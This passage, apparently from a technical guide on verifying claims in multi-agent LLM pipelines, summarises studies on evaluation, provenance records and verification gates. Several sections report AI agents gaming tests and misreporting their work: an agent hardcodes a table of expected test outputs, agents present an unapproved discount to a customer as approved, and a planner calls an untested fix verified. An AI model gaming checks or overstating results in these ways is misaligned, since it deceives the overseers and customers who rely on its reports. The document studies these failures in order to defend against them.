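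The experiment is a pilot by two independent researchers that used one open-ended task, one agent model and one judge. Two of its most striking numbers follow from the design. Self-report always accepts a change, and the out-of-band evaluator can't accept a harmful one because it uses the same count that defines harm.

The judge's results are therefore the important ones, and they rest on 18 cycles. The judge accepted 4 of 10 harmful changes and 5 of 8 improvements. A random selection of nine of the 18 changes would include at least five improvements about 32 per cent of the time. So the pilot can't show that the judge did better than chance or measure its error rate precisely.

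Park and Choi also changed their definition of the main error after registering it. Their draft plan counted only accepted changes with an effect of exactly zero. Under that definition, all three evaluators had an error rate of 0 on the sign-up task, because the bad changes all had negative effects. They disclose the change and report both results. The new definition makes more sense, since accepting a harmful change is worse than accepting a useless one, but the result is exploratory.

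The simulated visitors are a harder problem, because the simulator is built so that testimonials don't help. A judge who expects them to help is therefore counted as wrong, even though real visitors might have proved the judge right. Park and Choi reply that real website tests often contradict experts too, and cite reports that about two-thirds of plausible ideas fail to improve the figure they target. Those reports support the direction of the result, but not its size.

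Even so, the argument for out-of-band evaluation doesn't depend on the exact percentages, because a judge that reads only the agent's files can't count sign-ups. Most requirements for the Norvane report resemble the five visible ones in the second task, because code or a judge can compare the draft with the list of cost categories. But verifying the figures requires opening the source document and checking each claim separately.

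### Gaming the measure

An outside measure can still reward the wrong thing. In the sign-up experiment, the agent once removed the step where visitors confirmed their email address. The simulator counted 7 more sign-ups, but the judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. The judge was wrong by the simulator's standard, but a business that wants real customers would probably agree with the judge.

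Coding agents face the same problem when tests are the only measure. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. A second set of tests, which they couldn't see, combined the same features as a real user would. The gap is

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

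Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the model, but their results on the hidden tests were very different. The largest gap between visible and hidden results was 21 percentage points for tasks whose reference solution has fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those above 25,000 lines. Program size explains only part of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21).

In the most extreme example, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run. The agent computed the expected outputs for the visible tests in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The software managing the run chose the table-based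 program because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues count every gap as "reward hacking", but deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features failed to work together. For this reason, one database passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. A pipeline that stops when the visible tests pass would accept both programs.

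Adding visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. Longer runs didn't reliably help either. In an earlier version of the study, where agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors, the difference between the share of tasks with apparent gains and the share with real gains grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Asking the model to review its own history for signs of gaming reduced the problem in two of four settings on that benchmark, but in one setting on another benchmark it raised the rate from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent.

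The Norvane list has weaknesses of its own:

| What an agent might do | Effect on the list | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Enter "no source found" without searching | R falls | Code accepts the entry only if the log contains the searches |
| Delete a cost category | R falls | Only code or a person can change the list of categories |
| Delete every sentence that fails a check | F falls | A category without text becomes an open requirement again, which costs a discovery |
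| Break and repair the same total in turn | I keeps returning to 3 | Code discards a change that only adds failing checks |

The limit on discoveries can also lead a model to underreport them. If the model can see in its prompt that one more discovery will stop the run, it may leave that discovery out, so the prompt shouldn't include the count.

Some checks should also stay hidden from the agents. At the end of a Norvane run, code could pick ten figures at random and trace them back to the documents. If the draft passes every visible check but four of the ten figures have no support, the visible checks are too weak. Hidden checks lose their value if the agents receive detailed results from them, because the agents can then target exactly those points in the next draft. Park and Choi similarly note that it could eventually be possible to work out from their simulator's numbers how it weighs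 each feature. A plain "accepted" or "rejected" reveals less, and in their pilot it worked nearly as well.

### Results that arrive too late

The simulator in the sign-up experiment returned results immediately and without noise, but real results take longer. Suppose 5 per cent of a website's visitors sign up, and a change raises this to 5.5 per cent. A test needs about 31,000 visitors for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At 1,000 visitors a day, that takes about two months, during which an agent can make hundreds of changes.

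Small differences in this count are mostly chance, so a rise alone is not enough reason to accept a change. Park and Choi suggest using an interval estimate of the difference instead. The pipeline keeps the change if the whole interval lies above zero and removes it if the whole interval lies below. Otherwise it collects more data until a deadline, when a person decides. The sample size should be fixed in advance, or the method should allow for repeated checks, because checking an ordinary 95 per cent interval every day makes a false gain more likely.

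While it waits, the pipeline can use a quicker measure, such as the share of visitors who start the form. For each change, it should record what the quick measure predicted and compare that with the real result later. A few correct predictions aren't enough reason to trust the measure. In the run that went from 33 sign-ups to 104 and back to 91, the agent's own claims were right in the first three cycles and wrong in the next three.

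The pipeline should also limit how many changes can await a result at once. If sign-ups drop while twenty untested changes are on the site, the agent can't tell which one to remove. With a limit of two, it has to wait or turn to work that doesn't affect the page. That work needs separate acceptance criteria, because a rule requiring more sign-ups would reject repairs and code cleanup. The rule would also reject changes that have to make things worse before they improve. The idle allowance in the Norvane list addresses this by permitting a few steps without visible progress.

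In the real service, Park and Choi's design counts the days since the outside figures last changed. Once the count passes a threshold, analysis alone no longer counts as progress, and a cycle has to release something meant to attract users, improve the product in a way that outsiders confirm, or refer the decision upward. They haven't tested this rule separately, and a threshold shorter than the normal delay before results appear would trigger it even when the work is going well.

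## Keeping a claim's source and status attached to it

On the Norvane progress list, a cost category is finished once its paragraph passes the checks. By then, several models may have rewritten the paragraph, and any rewrite can change a claim.

### One sentence through four handoffs

Suppose the researcher finds this sentence in a trade magazine: "A former plant manager thinks closing the factory may have cost Norvane as much as $5 million, but the company has not confirmed this." The claim then goes through four handoffs.

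| Handoff | Text passed on | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to analyst | "According to a former plant manager, closing the factory cost up to $5 million." | "Thinks", "may have" and the lack of confirmation are gone |
| Analyst to writer | "The factory closure cost about $5 million." | The source is gone, and an upper limit has become an estimate |
| Writer to reviewer | "Norvane spent $5 million on severance pay and equipment removal when it closed a factory." | Two details are new |
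| Reviewer to writer | "Move the confirmed $5 million closure cost to the opening." | An unconfirmed figure has become a confirmed one |

Most of these edits look harmless on their own. An agent shortening a text can cut "may have" and leave a grammatical sentence, and severance pay is a likely cost of closing a factory. The controls described so far would not catch the problem, because the $5 million matches an entry in the list of figures and only figures that the analyst computes are marked "calculated" or "estimate".

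According to *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026), the loss occurs because a handoff can pass on a result without the uncertainty behind it. A structured format doesn't prevent this, as the 6 in Norvane's logistics field showed.

### A discount that nobody approved

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes in a simulated company. The framework tests for failures that arise between agents even when each agent's own actions look reasonable.

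In the scenario, a customer wants an 18 per cent discount for renewing a contract. At a meeting, a finance manager is personally inclined to support it. Only a pricing committee can approve the discount, and nobody has asked it to. One agent summarises the meeting transcript, which none of the later agents sees. Other agents use the summary to update the customer database, prepare a sales forecast and draft an email to the customer. A sales agent then decides whether to send the email.

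Ma and colleagues ran this workflow 150 times with ten models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. A judge model compared each document with the facts and had to support every verdict with a quote from the document. The table gives the share of documents that misstated each kind of information.

| Information | First summary | First database record | Email sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How tentative the manager's view was | 93.8% | 54.9% | 36.0% |
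| Whether anyone had made a decision | 2.1% | 28.7% | 25.0% |
| Whether anyone had requested approval | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.2% |
| Which issues were still open | 18.5% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| The scope of the request | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.0% |

The manager's hedge was missing from 137 of 146 first summaries, but none got the scope wrong. Few of these summaries contained a false decision, but 43 of the 150 database records did. The database agent had only 200 characters for a note and had to choose one of four status values, none of which meant "one person is in favour and the approver doesn't know".

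The percentages in the first row may fall because the judge accepted a cautious word such as "pending" as tentative enough. Later agents never saw the transcript, so the drop doesn't mean that they recovered the hedge.

In one recorded run, the false approval developed like this:

1. The first summary left out the manager's hedge.
2. The database agent entered a review status, although nobody had submitted the request.
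3. The next two documents still mentioned that the discount needed approval.
4. The agent that combined the documents first recognised that approval was missing, but later sent the customer an email presenting the discount as approved.

In 89.3 per cent of runs, at least one document correctly showed that approval was missing or that nobody had requested it. But in the 50 runs where the database record and the summary disagreed, the agent combining them chose the more definite version 41 times and the less definite one 9 times, and it never flagged the conflict.

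Later stages caught many of the errors. False information appeared at some handoff in 96 runs, and in 60 of these it didn't reach the customer. Of the 100 runs that sent an email, 38 sent one with a wrong decision or approval status. These were 25.3 per cent of all runs. Each of the ten models sent between 1 and 9 wrong emails in 15 runs.

Ma and colleagues built the scenario to provoke the failure, so these rates don't show how often agents mislead customers in ordinary companies. The scenario had an inadequate status field, an approver who stayed silent unless asked, and in most runs a close deadline. The same pattern also appeared in logs from other systems. In one system, a coding agent reported that it still had to install a library before it could run a test, and included the output it expected. The planning agent treated this expected output as a real test result and declared the fix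 verified.

### What the interventions changed

Ma and colleagues compared the basic workflow with four variants, running each version 30 times.

| Version | Emails sent | Emails with a wrong status | Share of sent emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic workflow, 18 days to the end of the quarter | 21 | 9 | 43% |
| 120 days to the end of the quarter | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| When documents disagree, prefer the less definite one | 21 | 5 | 24% |
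| Mandatory question to the approver | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Four extra database fields, including approver details | 25 | 12 | 48% |

Removing the time pressure cut the number of wrong emails, but mainly because the agents sent fewer emails. Preferring the less definite document is more promising, because the agents sent as many emails as before and 16 of the 21 were correct. The evidence is still weak, because if 14 errors fell at random across two sets of 30 runs, a gap of four or more between them would occur about 36 per cent of the time.

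The approver received the mandatory question in 29 of 30 runs, but seven wrong emails still went out. A correct answer doesn't help if nobody updates the documents agents have already written.

The extra fields were meant to give the agents room to record the true status, but agents in this version made the most errors and contacted the approver least often. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may take a completed approval field as proof that a review happened. The increase from 9 to 12 could also be chance, but there is no sign that the fields helped.

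In a separate test of a repaired workflow, the sales agent had instructions to check before sending that its email didn't describe unfinished approvals as complete. The agent sent an email in all 20 runs, and three of the emails were wrong. These runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also judged the emails. It was not among the ten models in the main test, so its error rate without the repair is unknown. In the remaining errors, an old summary had overwritten a later approval, or an earlier document had already turned an open request into an approved one. Ma and colleagues conclude that the workflow needs a single versioned record of the decision, so that code or an agent can compare every document with it.

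### Five rewrites by small models

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested whether a claim stays intact when it has a *provenance record*, which is attached data giving the claim's source, evidence, verification status and history.

The experiment used only claims from FEVER, a dataset for checking statements against Wikipedia, that the available evidence could neither support nor refute. Each claim went through five stages, and at each one a model wrote a summary for the next. In some chains the same model did all five stages. The mixed chain used Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, always in that order. Without records, each model received only the previous summary. With records, it also received the claim's status, source, evidence and history in separate fields, and had to return them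 with the claim.

Cao and Dou compared the result with the original using a model that estimates the probability that one text implies another. They counted two texts as equivalent if the probability was at least 0.30 in both directions. They chose this low threshold because it best matched human-reviewed labels for 145 outputs.

| After five stages | One model, no records | One model, with records | Mixed chain, no records | Mixed chain, with records |
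|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Original claim with additions | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Only part of the claim left | 3.9% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Claim lost | 7.4% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% |

In the chains with one model and no records, a quarter of the claims had changed after the first rewrite, and the next four rewrites together changed another 12 per cent. The first summary mattered most, as it did for the manager's hedge. In the mixed chain, the share of equivalent claims fell most at the Mistral stage, from 79.3 to 41.6 per cent. The models always ran in the same order, so the drop could be due to the model, its position or the text it received.

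The prompt may have made matters worse. It asked every model for a "concise verified summary", although no stage verified anything.

### Did the records help, or only the copying?

The gain from 31.3 to 95.7 per cent may have little to do with knowing the source, because a model that receives a claim in a separate field and has to return the same field can copy it. The models probably copied nearly every claim word for word in the first three stages of the mixed chain with records, where every output was equivalent to the original and the average distance between their embeddings was 0.000.

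A fairer comparison would add a third group that gets the claim in a separate field but no source, status or evidence. If that group also kept about 96 per cent of its claims intact, the separate field would explain the result. Cao and Dou didn't test the parts separately, but they list doing so as future work.

No one checked whether the claims were true, either. A score of 97 per cent means that claims without sufficient evidence arrived almost unchanged. That is useful if they keep the status "unsupported", because a later stage can then avoid relying on them. But the same method would preserve a false claim labelled "verified" just as well.

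The models also damaged the records. In the chains that used a single model, between 84 and 94 per cent of outputs at each stage returned all the fields correctly. In the mixed chain, only 64.6 per cent of Mistral's outputs did. Granite, the next model, scored 99.9 per cent, but the test compared its output only with the record it received, which Mistral might already have damaged. At most 64.6 per cent of the records in that chain can have come through every stage intact.

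All five models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the models in most commercial agents. Larger models may copy more reliably, but they still drop hedges when they summarise, as the tests with GPT-5.5 and others showed.

Structured fields worked well in Cao and Dou's experiment but didn't help in the discount scenario, probably because of who filled them in. Cao and Dou supplied correct values before the first stage. In the discount scenario, an agent had to fill in the fields from a summary that had usually lost the hedge already. So a pipeline should create the record when it reads the source, before any model summarises it.

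### A citation is not support

A record can contain a source and still mislead. Suppose Norvane's writer cites the annual report after "Norvane spent $6 million on logistics". The report doesn't support that claim, because it contains no logistics costs. The citation looks reasonable because the analyst calculated the $6 million from the $48 million in the report.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing agents' evidence and actions, separate several relations that a plain reference mixes up:

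- A source is *cited* if the agent presents it as support.
- A claim is *derived* from a source if someone produced it by transforming the source's content.
- A source *influenced* a claim if the claim would have been different without it.
- A source *supports* a claim if its content justifies the claim.

The annual report meets the first three conditions for the logistics figure but not the fourth. A false entry in memory can likewise cause an action without justifying it.

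The survey also distinguishes how such a link gets into the record. Software can log it during the run, a person or model can judge it afterwards, or the agent can declare it. A log can prove that the analyst opened the annual report, but it can't prove that the report supports the claim, because that requires judging the content. A citation the agent writes is only a declaration, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues rate as the weakest kind of link.

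Code can check whether a quotation appears in the source cited for it. Ma and colleagues had an agent inspect 100 recorded runs for failures. With a fixed report format, search tools and an automatic check that every quotation appeared in the step it cited, 80 of 81 findings had citations that led to the right place. With a short free-text prompt, the same model produced 87 findings, of which 42 had citations that did. The format, tools and check changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered most. Even a genuine quotation may not support the finding.

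### A usable provenance record

Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose treating each claim as a separate item with its own evidence and verification results. In their example, an agent writes that a method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, but the experiment log shows a smaller gain. Because the claim's record points to the exact row and value in the log, a reviewer can find the mismatch without reading every model call. The proposal comes without an experiment, but its structure suits Norvane well. Here is a record for the closure claim:

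| Field | Content for the closure claim | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | N-017 | Code |
| Text | "A former plant manager thinks closing the factory may have cost Norvane as much as $5 million." | The researcher proposes it, and code locks it |
| Source locator | Magazine, issue, page and hash of the saved copy | Code, from the log of the tool call |
| Evidence | The full sentence, including "the company has not confirmed this" | The researcher selects it, and code copies it from the saved page |
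| Status | Unverified | Code, when a check ends |
| Verified by | Empty | Code, when a check ends |
| Derived from | Empty, because the claim comes directly from a source | Code |

The *text* has to include the hedge and say whose view it is. If the field held only "closure cost: $5 million", the record would contain a claim the source never made.

The *source locator* should point to a saved copy, because a web page can change after the researcher has read it. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), the software rejects a claim if its locator is incomplete or the source can't be retrieved.

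The *evidence* should be an exact passage. The researcher marks where the passage starts and ends, and code copies it, because the hedge could be lost in retyping.

*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) uses a single field with five values: unverified, self-verified, peer-verified, tool-verified and human-verified. These values show who checked a claim, but not what the check found. It is clearer to record the outcome in a *status* field, with values such as "supported", "contradicted" and "needs a person", and to name the checker in a separate *verified by* field. Every list of values also needs one for "no decision yet", or an agent will pick the nearest wrong one, as the database agent did with the discount. The checks at the handoff determine each claim's status.

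*Derived from* is the hardest field to fill in. When code computes the cost per unit, it can record exactly which figures it used. But when a model writes a conclusion after reading twelve records, code can record only that the model received all twelve. It can list them all, which will include some that made no difference, or ask the model which ones it used and label the answer as a declaration. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues, finding out which inputs influenced the output takes further work, such as rerunning the step without one of them. Listing every record is safer for Norvane, because if a source turns out to be false, a missing link would hide a conclusion that has to be withdrawn.

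No model should be able to change these fields once code has saved them. Models receive a read-only copy and refer to a claim by its identifier. If the writer's output contains N-017, code looks up the record and passes it on unchanged, so the result doesn't depend on how well a model copies. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) offers some support for this. In its tests, a model acting as auditor found that information about a restriction had been lost in 28.3 per cent of 120 handoffs where a summary put a deadline first, and in none of the 120 handoffs that passed the state on directly.

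The writer still has to produce readable sentences, so it may reword a claim. When it does, code creates a new record, links it to the original, N-017, and sets its status to "unverified". "The factory closure cost about $5 million" would then need its own check, even if someone had already verified the original. This rule adds checks, but without it the new sentence would take on the original's status without being checked.

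A correction should also add a new entry to the log. In the design by Yin and colleagues, the old claim stays and a new verification result records the contradiction. Code can chain the entries with hashes to protect them against tampering, as in Seck's review log. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found little reporting of such protection in the systems they reviewed.

The records should be stored outside the conversation, so that the analyst's prompt includes only those needed for its current task. When the software summarises the conversation to fit the context window, the stored text keeps the qualifier "may have", and code can put that text back into the prompt whenever a stage needs it.

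## Checking a claim before the next stage relies on it

At each handoff in the Norvane pipeline, a *gate* decides which unverified claims to promote.

### From a sentence to a status

Suppose the writer hands over this sentence: "Norvane spent $5 million on severance pay and equipment removal when it closed a factory." The gate can process it in six steps:

1. A model splits the text into claims that can be true or false on their own. Here there are three: Norvane closed a factory, the closure cost $5 million, and the money went on severance pay and equipment removal.
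2. Code confirms that every number in the text belongs to a claim, because the model may have skipped some.
3. Code chooses a check for each claim by its type.
4. Code fetches the source named in the claim's record, and the check compares the claim with it.
5. Code promotes the claim if every required check passes and rejects it if the source contradicts it. Otherwise the claim stays "unverified".
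6. Rejected claims go back to the stage that wrote them, with the reason. The number of returns has a bound.

The trade magazine supports the first claim but not the second as worded, because it gives $5 million only as one former manager's upper limit and doesn't mention severance pay. A checker that judged the whole sentence at once might have approved it, since the factory and the $5 million both appear in the source. But splitting a sentence can also strip a claim of context it needs. "Costs rose 9 per cent" can't be checked without the year and the kind of cost, so each claim has to keep those details and any hedge.

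| Type of claim | Example | Check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | "Operating costs were $48 million in 2025" | Code compares the number, unit and year with the cited line | Whether the source is right |
| Computed value | "Operating costs per unit rose 4 per cent" | Code repeats the calculation from the recorded inputs | Whether the inputs are right |
| Interpretation | "The company blames gas prices for the increase" | A model reads the claim next to the cited passage | Whether the model understood the passage |
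| Compliance with a rule | "The discount is within the contract" | Code compares the discount with the contract's limit | Whether the contract is current |
| Absence | "The annual report gives no logistics costs" | Code searches the whole report, and a model reads the pages on costs | Whether the figure appears under another name |

### Fetching the evidence separately

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* presents Sauron, a system that takes a similar approach. It grades a personal assistant's finished runs against a list of criteria. In one example, a user asked the assistant to track February spending and update a report. One criterion was that the report's total for Amazon purchases match the account data.

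A model acting as investigator searches the run's log and the final files. For example, it found $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data. It submits each finding as a claim with an evidence type and a source locator. A separate verifier then fetches the source itself instead of using the investigator's copy. Code compares exact values. For an interpretation, a second model call decides whether the cited passage fully supports the claim. This call receives only the claim and the passage, because the investigator's reasoning could bias the answer.

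Two of Sauron's rules are worth copying. First, a mechanical check verifies a claim only if it tests exactly what the claim states. Finding $1,147 in the report, for example, doesn't verify "the Amazon total is correct". Second, a search without results proves absence only within the material it covered, so the search logs behind a "no source found" should list the documents searched.

The main test used 2,586 criteria that human annotators had already graded across 100 runs. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97 per cent of all failures, and 94 per cent of the criteria it marked as failed had really failed. These figures combine into an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best competing system. Checking all the criteria cost $297.69, or about 12 cents each.

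A second test inserted faults into recorded runs, such as a claim about an action the agent never took, and paired each faulty run with a clean one. Sauron detected 97 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 per cent of the clean runs. The best competitor, a judge model with the complete log in its prompt, detected 84 per cent and raised false alarms on 13 per cent. Having the evidence was therefore not enough without a way to check claims against it.

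The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. Removing claim verification lowered F1 by 0.03 and cost by 40 per cent. Removing only the model that checks interpretations lowered F1 by the same amount. Having that model check exact values, instead of code, made no measurable difference, but claims about exact values were rare in this test. Hiding the log lowered F1 the most, by 0.15, so a gate should be able to read the log as well as the text it receives.

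These are good results, but they come from one assistant, and the same researchers designed the faults and the checker. Sauron also graded runs after they ended, so the tests don't show what happens when such a checker blocks a handoff.

### Promotion decided by code

Marking a claim as usable adds nothing if the agent that wrote the claim can also approve it. In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) leave approval to code. Their system writes investment briefings about Korean companies. Each statement starts as a candidate and becomes usable only when it has a registered source, an evidence record, a company, a claim type, a rule for its use and a verification state. For example, the system approved Samsung Electronics' 2024 revenue of 300.9 trillion won and operating income of 32.7 trillion won, both taken from an official filing. A briefing can then give the operating margin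 as 10.9 per cent, which code can recalculate.

The model turns promoted claims into readable text, and code checks the text before a reader gets it. If the text fails, a template produces an answer from the same claims. For Norvane, the template would print "Operating costs: $48 million (annual report)". The result is dull but usable, and the run doesn't have to stop.

Ahn and Kim tested whether instructions alone were enough by keeping the model fixed and changing only the enforcement. They ran each version 120 times and designed 30 of those runs to lure the model into recommending a share or revealing internal identifiers.

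| Enforcement | Violations that reached the reader | Runs with a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 30 | 120 |
| Separate filter that can redact or refuse | 0 | 88 |
| Check by code, with the template as a fallback | 0 | 120 |

The model broke the rules in all 30 runs designed to provoke violations, even though the rules were in its prompt. In a further 270 runs with three models, the code's checks for such violations passed every time. But 72 of the 270 answers failed at least one other check even after any fallback, and 18 lacked the references to the claims the system had selected, an omission that code can record without correcting.

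None of this shows that the promoted claims were true. Ahn and Kim deliberately broke seven parts of a valid run, and their validators caught all seven. But the tests covered only references, structure and forbidden language. If someone had copied Samsung's revenue wrongly into the claim store, every check could still have passed.

### Why the checks are joined by "and"

Suppose the gate runs five checks on "Norvane spent $6 million on logistics in 2025". The number has the right format, the year is right, the draft uses the figure consistently, and 12 per cent of $48 million is about $6 million. The fifth check fails because the 12 per cent has no source. A gate that averaged the results would give the claim 80 per cent, which could be mistaken for a passing score.

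Nechepurenko (2026), in *Axient*, which deals with evidence for financial transactions on blockchains, rules this out by definition. If g₁ to gₙ are the required checks for a claim q, each with the value 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise, then

P(q) = g₁(q) ∧ g₂(q) ∧ … ∧ gₙ(q)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so one check that returns 0 makes the whole expression 0. A check with an unknown result can't count as 1. If the annual report is temporarily unavailable, the claim remains unverified, even if no evidence contradicts it.

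Requiring a claim to pass every check makes false alarms more likely. If each of five checks fails 2 per cent of correct claims, and the mistakes are independent, nearly 10 per cent of correct claims will fail at least one. A check should therefore be required only if failing it would make the claim unfit to use. Other checks can add notes for the next stage.

False alarms can cancel out the benefit of a gate. In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested gates that use only code to check each handoff against a contract, in 522 runs of six simulated workflows. The gates stopped 94 runs, and a manual review found that 35 of the stops were false alarms caused by faults in the validators. When Elina counted only the gated runs that finished or stopped on a confirmed defect, they scored higher than ungated runs in five workflows. When all remaining stops counted as failures, gated runs scored lower than ungated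 ones in four of the six. The paper's first version reported gains in all six because some of the scoring programs treated any early stop as a success.

A failed check on one Norvane figure should therefore hold back that figure and leave the rest of the report moving.

### 346 errors in a financial pipeline

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) reports the most direct test of gates at handoffs. Its pipeline resembles Norvane's. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, which the other agents don't have. An analyst then computes changes and ratios, a writer produces a text of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the text for internal consistency.

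The experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a dataset of questions about company filings with known answers. Right after the first stage, a program inserted 346 errors, two or three per question. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. In the paper's illustration, Boeing's cost of goods sold changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3 per cent increase from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems, and the reviewer approves the text.

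The first experiment measured how well two detectors found the errors after each stage. One was GPT-4o, which had to spot suspicious claims without consulting any source. The other was a program that compared numbers with the known answers, the supporting passages and the researcher's original output.

| Output of | GPT-4o | Number comparison | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
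| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 72.0 to 50.9 per cent, and more than half of the drop came at the analyst's stage. A checker can easily compare a wrong cost figure with a filing, but has to work out which figures went into a growth rate to find the same error behind it.

Part of the fall may have happened because some of the wrong figures were no longer in the text for a detector to find. In a later experiment with a different model, where the pipeline ran without checks, only 60.7 per cent of the errors were still in the final report, because a short text leaves out many figures. Singh and Pawar describe the 23.7 per cent that neither detector found at the end as surviving undetected, but some of these may have dropped out of the text.

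### What the gates changed

The later experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and tested three versions of the pipeline. The first had no checks. The second checked the numbers in the finished report against the reference values. The third ran the same check at each of the three handoffs, marked wrong figures and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected ones.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at each handoff |
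|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without any inserted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates used no model calls and added about 0.9 seconds per run. They cut the surviving errors by nearly three-quarters, a drop too large to be chance.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the end check only recorded errors after the last agent had finished and couldn't correct them. Its reports therefore came from the same process as the unchecked ones, and the 2.3-point difference between them is presumably chance. The experiment shows that correcting errors works better than only recording them. To isolate the effect of timing, the end check would also need to be able to replace a wrong figure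 or send the report back to the researcher.

The quality score fell by 0.51 compared with the end check, which Singh and Pawar traced to missing figures. The gates raised 266 flags, only one of them a false alarm, but in 87 cases the next agent removed the wrong number without inserting the correct one. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's input. In the Norvane pipeline, this would mean that code replaces the figure instead of the writer.

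The size of the quality loss is uncertain. The two versions without gates differed by 0.28, even though the end check changed nothing in the reports. The gated reports scored only 0.23 lower than the unchecked ones, which is less than that accidental difference. The score also measured internal consistency and did not compare the reports with the filings, so a fluent report with a false figure could score higher than a correct one with a gap.

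A more serious limit is that the gates checked figures against reference values, which a pipeline that needs a researcher usually wouldn't have. Norvane's closest substitute is the saved copy of each source. Comparing "$48 million" with the cited line would catch a copying error, the kind the experiment inserted. It wouldn't catch the error if the researcher had cited the wrong year or a magazine had printed a wrong number. The experiment also left out errors below 5 per cent, and the gates accepted any figure within 2 per cent of the reference.

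### Do three gates work as three?

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting how many errors survive. If sₖ is the share of errors that gate k misses, then for a pipeline with n stages

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

The three gates flagged 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 per cent of the errors. If they missed errors independently, 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6 per cent, would pass all three. The measured share was 16.2 per cent.

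Multiplying the gates' miss rates is correct only if each gate's rate also holds for the errors that earlier gates missed. In that case, the three gates together would have caught 89.4 per cent of the errors. They caught 76.9 per cent, barely more than the first gate alone. The first gate missed 85 errors. At its overall rate, the second gate should have caught about 44 of those, but the second and third gates together caught only 5.

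The gates mostly missed the same errors, probably because all three ran the same comparison. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between prediction and result to format changes, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B". But the formula already counts errors that a gate misses for this reason as escapes. Format changes can explain the gap only if successive gates miss the same figures, which means the gates aren't independent.

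The rates themselves are also misleading, because their denominator is all 346 errors, including those that had already left the text.

| Gate after | Errors flagged | Errors still in the text | Flagged, as a share of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

The last column assumes that every flagged error was still in the text. On that assumption, the second gate did almost as well as the first on the errors that reached it. The third did worse, but not nearly as badly as 10.7 per cent suggests. About three-quarters of the errors were already gone by the third gate, so the paper's statement that nearly 90 per cent are beyond recovery by then is wrong.

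The first handoff is still the best place for an exact check, because figures are easiest to compare before any agent has used them in calculations or text. Singh and Pawar also recommend gates before writes to shared memory and at points where parallel branches merge. They didn't test either, but both make sense. A claim in shared memory, for instance, can reach every agent that reads it later.

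The experiment inserted errors only after the first stage, so the later gates had no new ones to find, and the results don't show that those gates are a waste. In the Norvane example, the analyst turned an upper limit into an estimate and the writer invented the severance pay, so a gate after the researcher would have come too early to catch either error. Each later gate should check the claims that are new or reworded at that point, and it can skip those that code has passed on unchanged. If a claim is important enough for a second check, it should use a different method from the first.

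### Claims without a ready reference

No document gives Norvane's logistics costs, so the gate has nothing to compare the claim with. It has four other options, all weaker than a direct comparison.

*Independent recomputation* means calculating the figure without the assumed 12 per cent, for example from the number of appliances shipped and a typical freight rate. A result of $5.5 million would give the estimate some support, but $11 million would mean that one of the assumptions is wrong. Code can also vary the doubtful input. If competitors spend between 8 and 16 per cent of their operating costs on logistics, the result lies between $3.8 million and $7.7 million. This calculation supports the claim "between $4 million and $8 million, based on competitors' spending".

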